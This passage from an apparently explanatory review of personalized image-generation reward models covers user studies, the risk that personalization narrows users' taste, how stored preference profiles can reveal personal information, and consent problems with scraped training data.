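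Seven students named the model that scored 70.8% on a standard benchmark as a favourite, and six named the one that scored 74.0%. The researchers note that preferences contradicted the benchmark, but four students named both models, so the one-vote difference means very little. The interviews are more useful. Some students wanted the app to save more photos and sort them later, while others wanted fewer. Several tried to work out what a model was responding to, and a few were frustrated when it didn't respond to a scene they wanted to capture. One said "this model used me", complaining that she had to satisfy the model instead of herself.

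The study recommends systems whose behaviour users can understand, adjust and reject. For an image reward, that could mean a slider like ViPer's, a list of inferred likes that the user can edit, and a way to switch personalization off. The list has to be accurate for this to work, and so far there is little evidence that the reasons generated by models such as PIGReward are accurate.

A control is of little use to someone who believes the software has better taste. Two of the students were willing to defer to the app. One assumed that machine learning models know much more than people do, and the other wanted advice on angles and lighting.

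### Does following past choices narrow taste?

A person who defers to a system trained on their own past choices may end up with less varied pictures and, eventually, a narrower taste. Guo and colleagues call a version of this "reversed alignment", in which users adapt to the preferences built into a generator. They also borrow the philosopher Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple number can replace a rich value, as when someone who wanted to be healthy ends up chasing a step count. Goree, Khoo and Crandall similarly fear that a dataset that treats some differences in taste as legitimate and others as errors may shape the taste it is meant to measure.

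The evidence covers only parts of these arguments. Patron and colleagues found that strengthening REBECA's personalization makes its pictures fit the user better but also makes them more alike. This narrower output may not narrow the user's taste, since someone could get bored with muted pictures and start looking for something else. None of the image studies described so far followed people for long enough to find out.

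A reward can also serve people badly without changing their taste. Suppose Ana wants a muted picture six times out of ten and a saturated one the other four, depending on her mood. A reward with a single weight on saturation learns a weak preference for muted pictures, so a search for the highest score gives her a muted picture every time. As in the problem of the sixty and the forty, the search ignores the minority preference, though here both preferences are Ana's.

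It is also unclear whether her past choices show what she would want on reflection. The news curation study described earlier gave a reason to doubt that quick clicks do. Asking people to choose a picture they would still want to see in a month might give better training data, though nobody seems to have tried this for image rewards.

Developers can limit the risk of narrowing users' taste by leaving some pictures unpersonalized, which also lets users show tastes missing from their past choices. To measure narrowing, researchers could randomly assign people to a personalized or an ordinary generator for several months, then have both groups choose from the same varied set of new pictures. If the personalized group chose a smaller range of styles, personalization would have narrowed their taste.

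### What a stored profile reveals

All of this requires a provider to keep a record of each user's taste, which can help identify that user. Even PPD's vectors, each made from only four choices, helped a classifier recognize users, though the users' prompts probably contributed.

A profile can also reveal facts the user never gave. Suppose 55% of younger users and 45% of older users prefer saturated pictures, and the two groups are equally large. Knowing that a user prefers them raises the chance that the user is young from 50% to only 55%. But ten independent clues of this strength, all pointing the same way, would raise it to 88%. Real clues overlap and often conflict, so the true figure would usually be lower, but a vector of 50 weights could contain many such clues.

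The form in which a user's history is recorded greatly affects how much personal information it reveals. PIGReward's input includes the user's past prompts, which can mention an illness, a religion or a child's name. PAT reduces the same kind of history to 50 numbers, which contain none of these details directly. PAMELA's predictor also takes a demographic profile, which could be left out because it adds little accuracy.

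With a weighted-sum reward, the weights could stay on the user's phone. The service would send several pictures, each with its 50 scores, and the phone would pick the best one. PAT's search of the starting noise would have to send the weights to the generator, and finding similar users requires comparing a newcomer's profile with other people's. Some of the better ways of serving new users therefore require more of their data to leave the phone.

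Earlier data collection also raises a consent problem. According to Taylor and colleagues, researchers took the photographs and ratings from the contest website without its members' consent. The LAION predictor now reflects those members' taste. If a user requests deletion, a provider can erase that user's 50 weights immediately, but it would have to retrain the shared scores to remove the influence of the user's choices.
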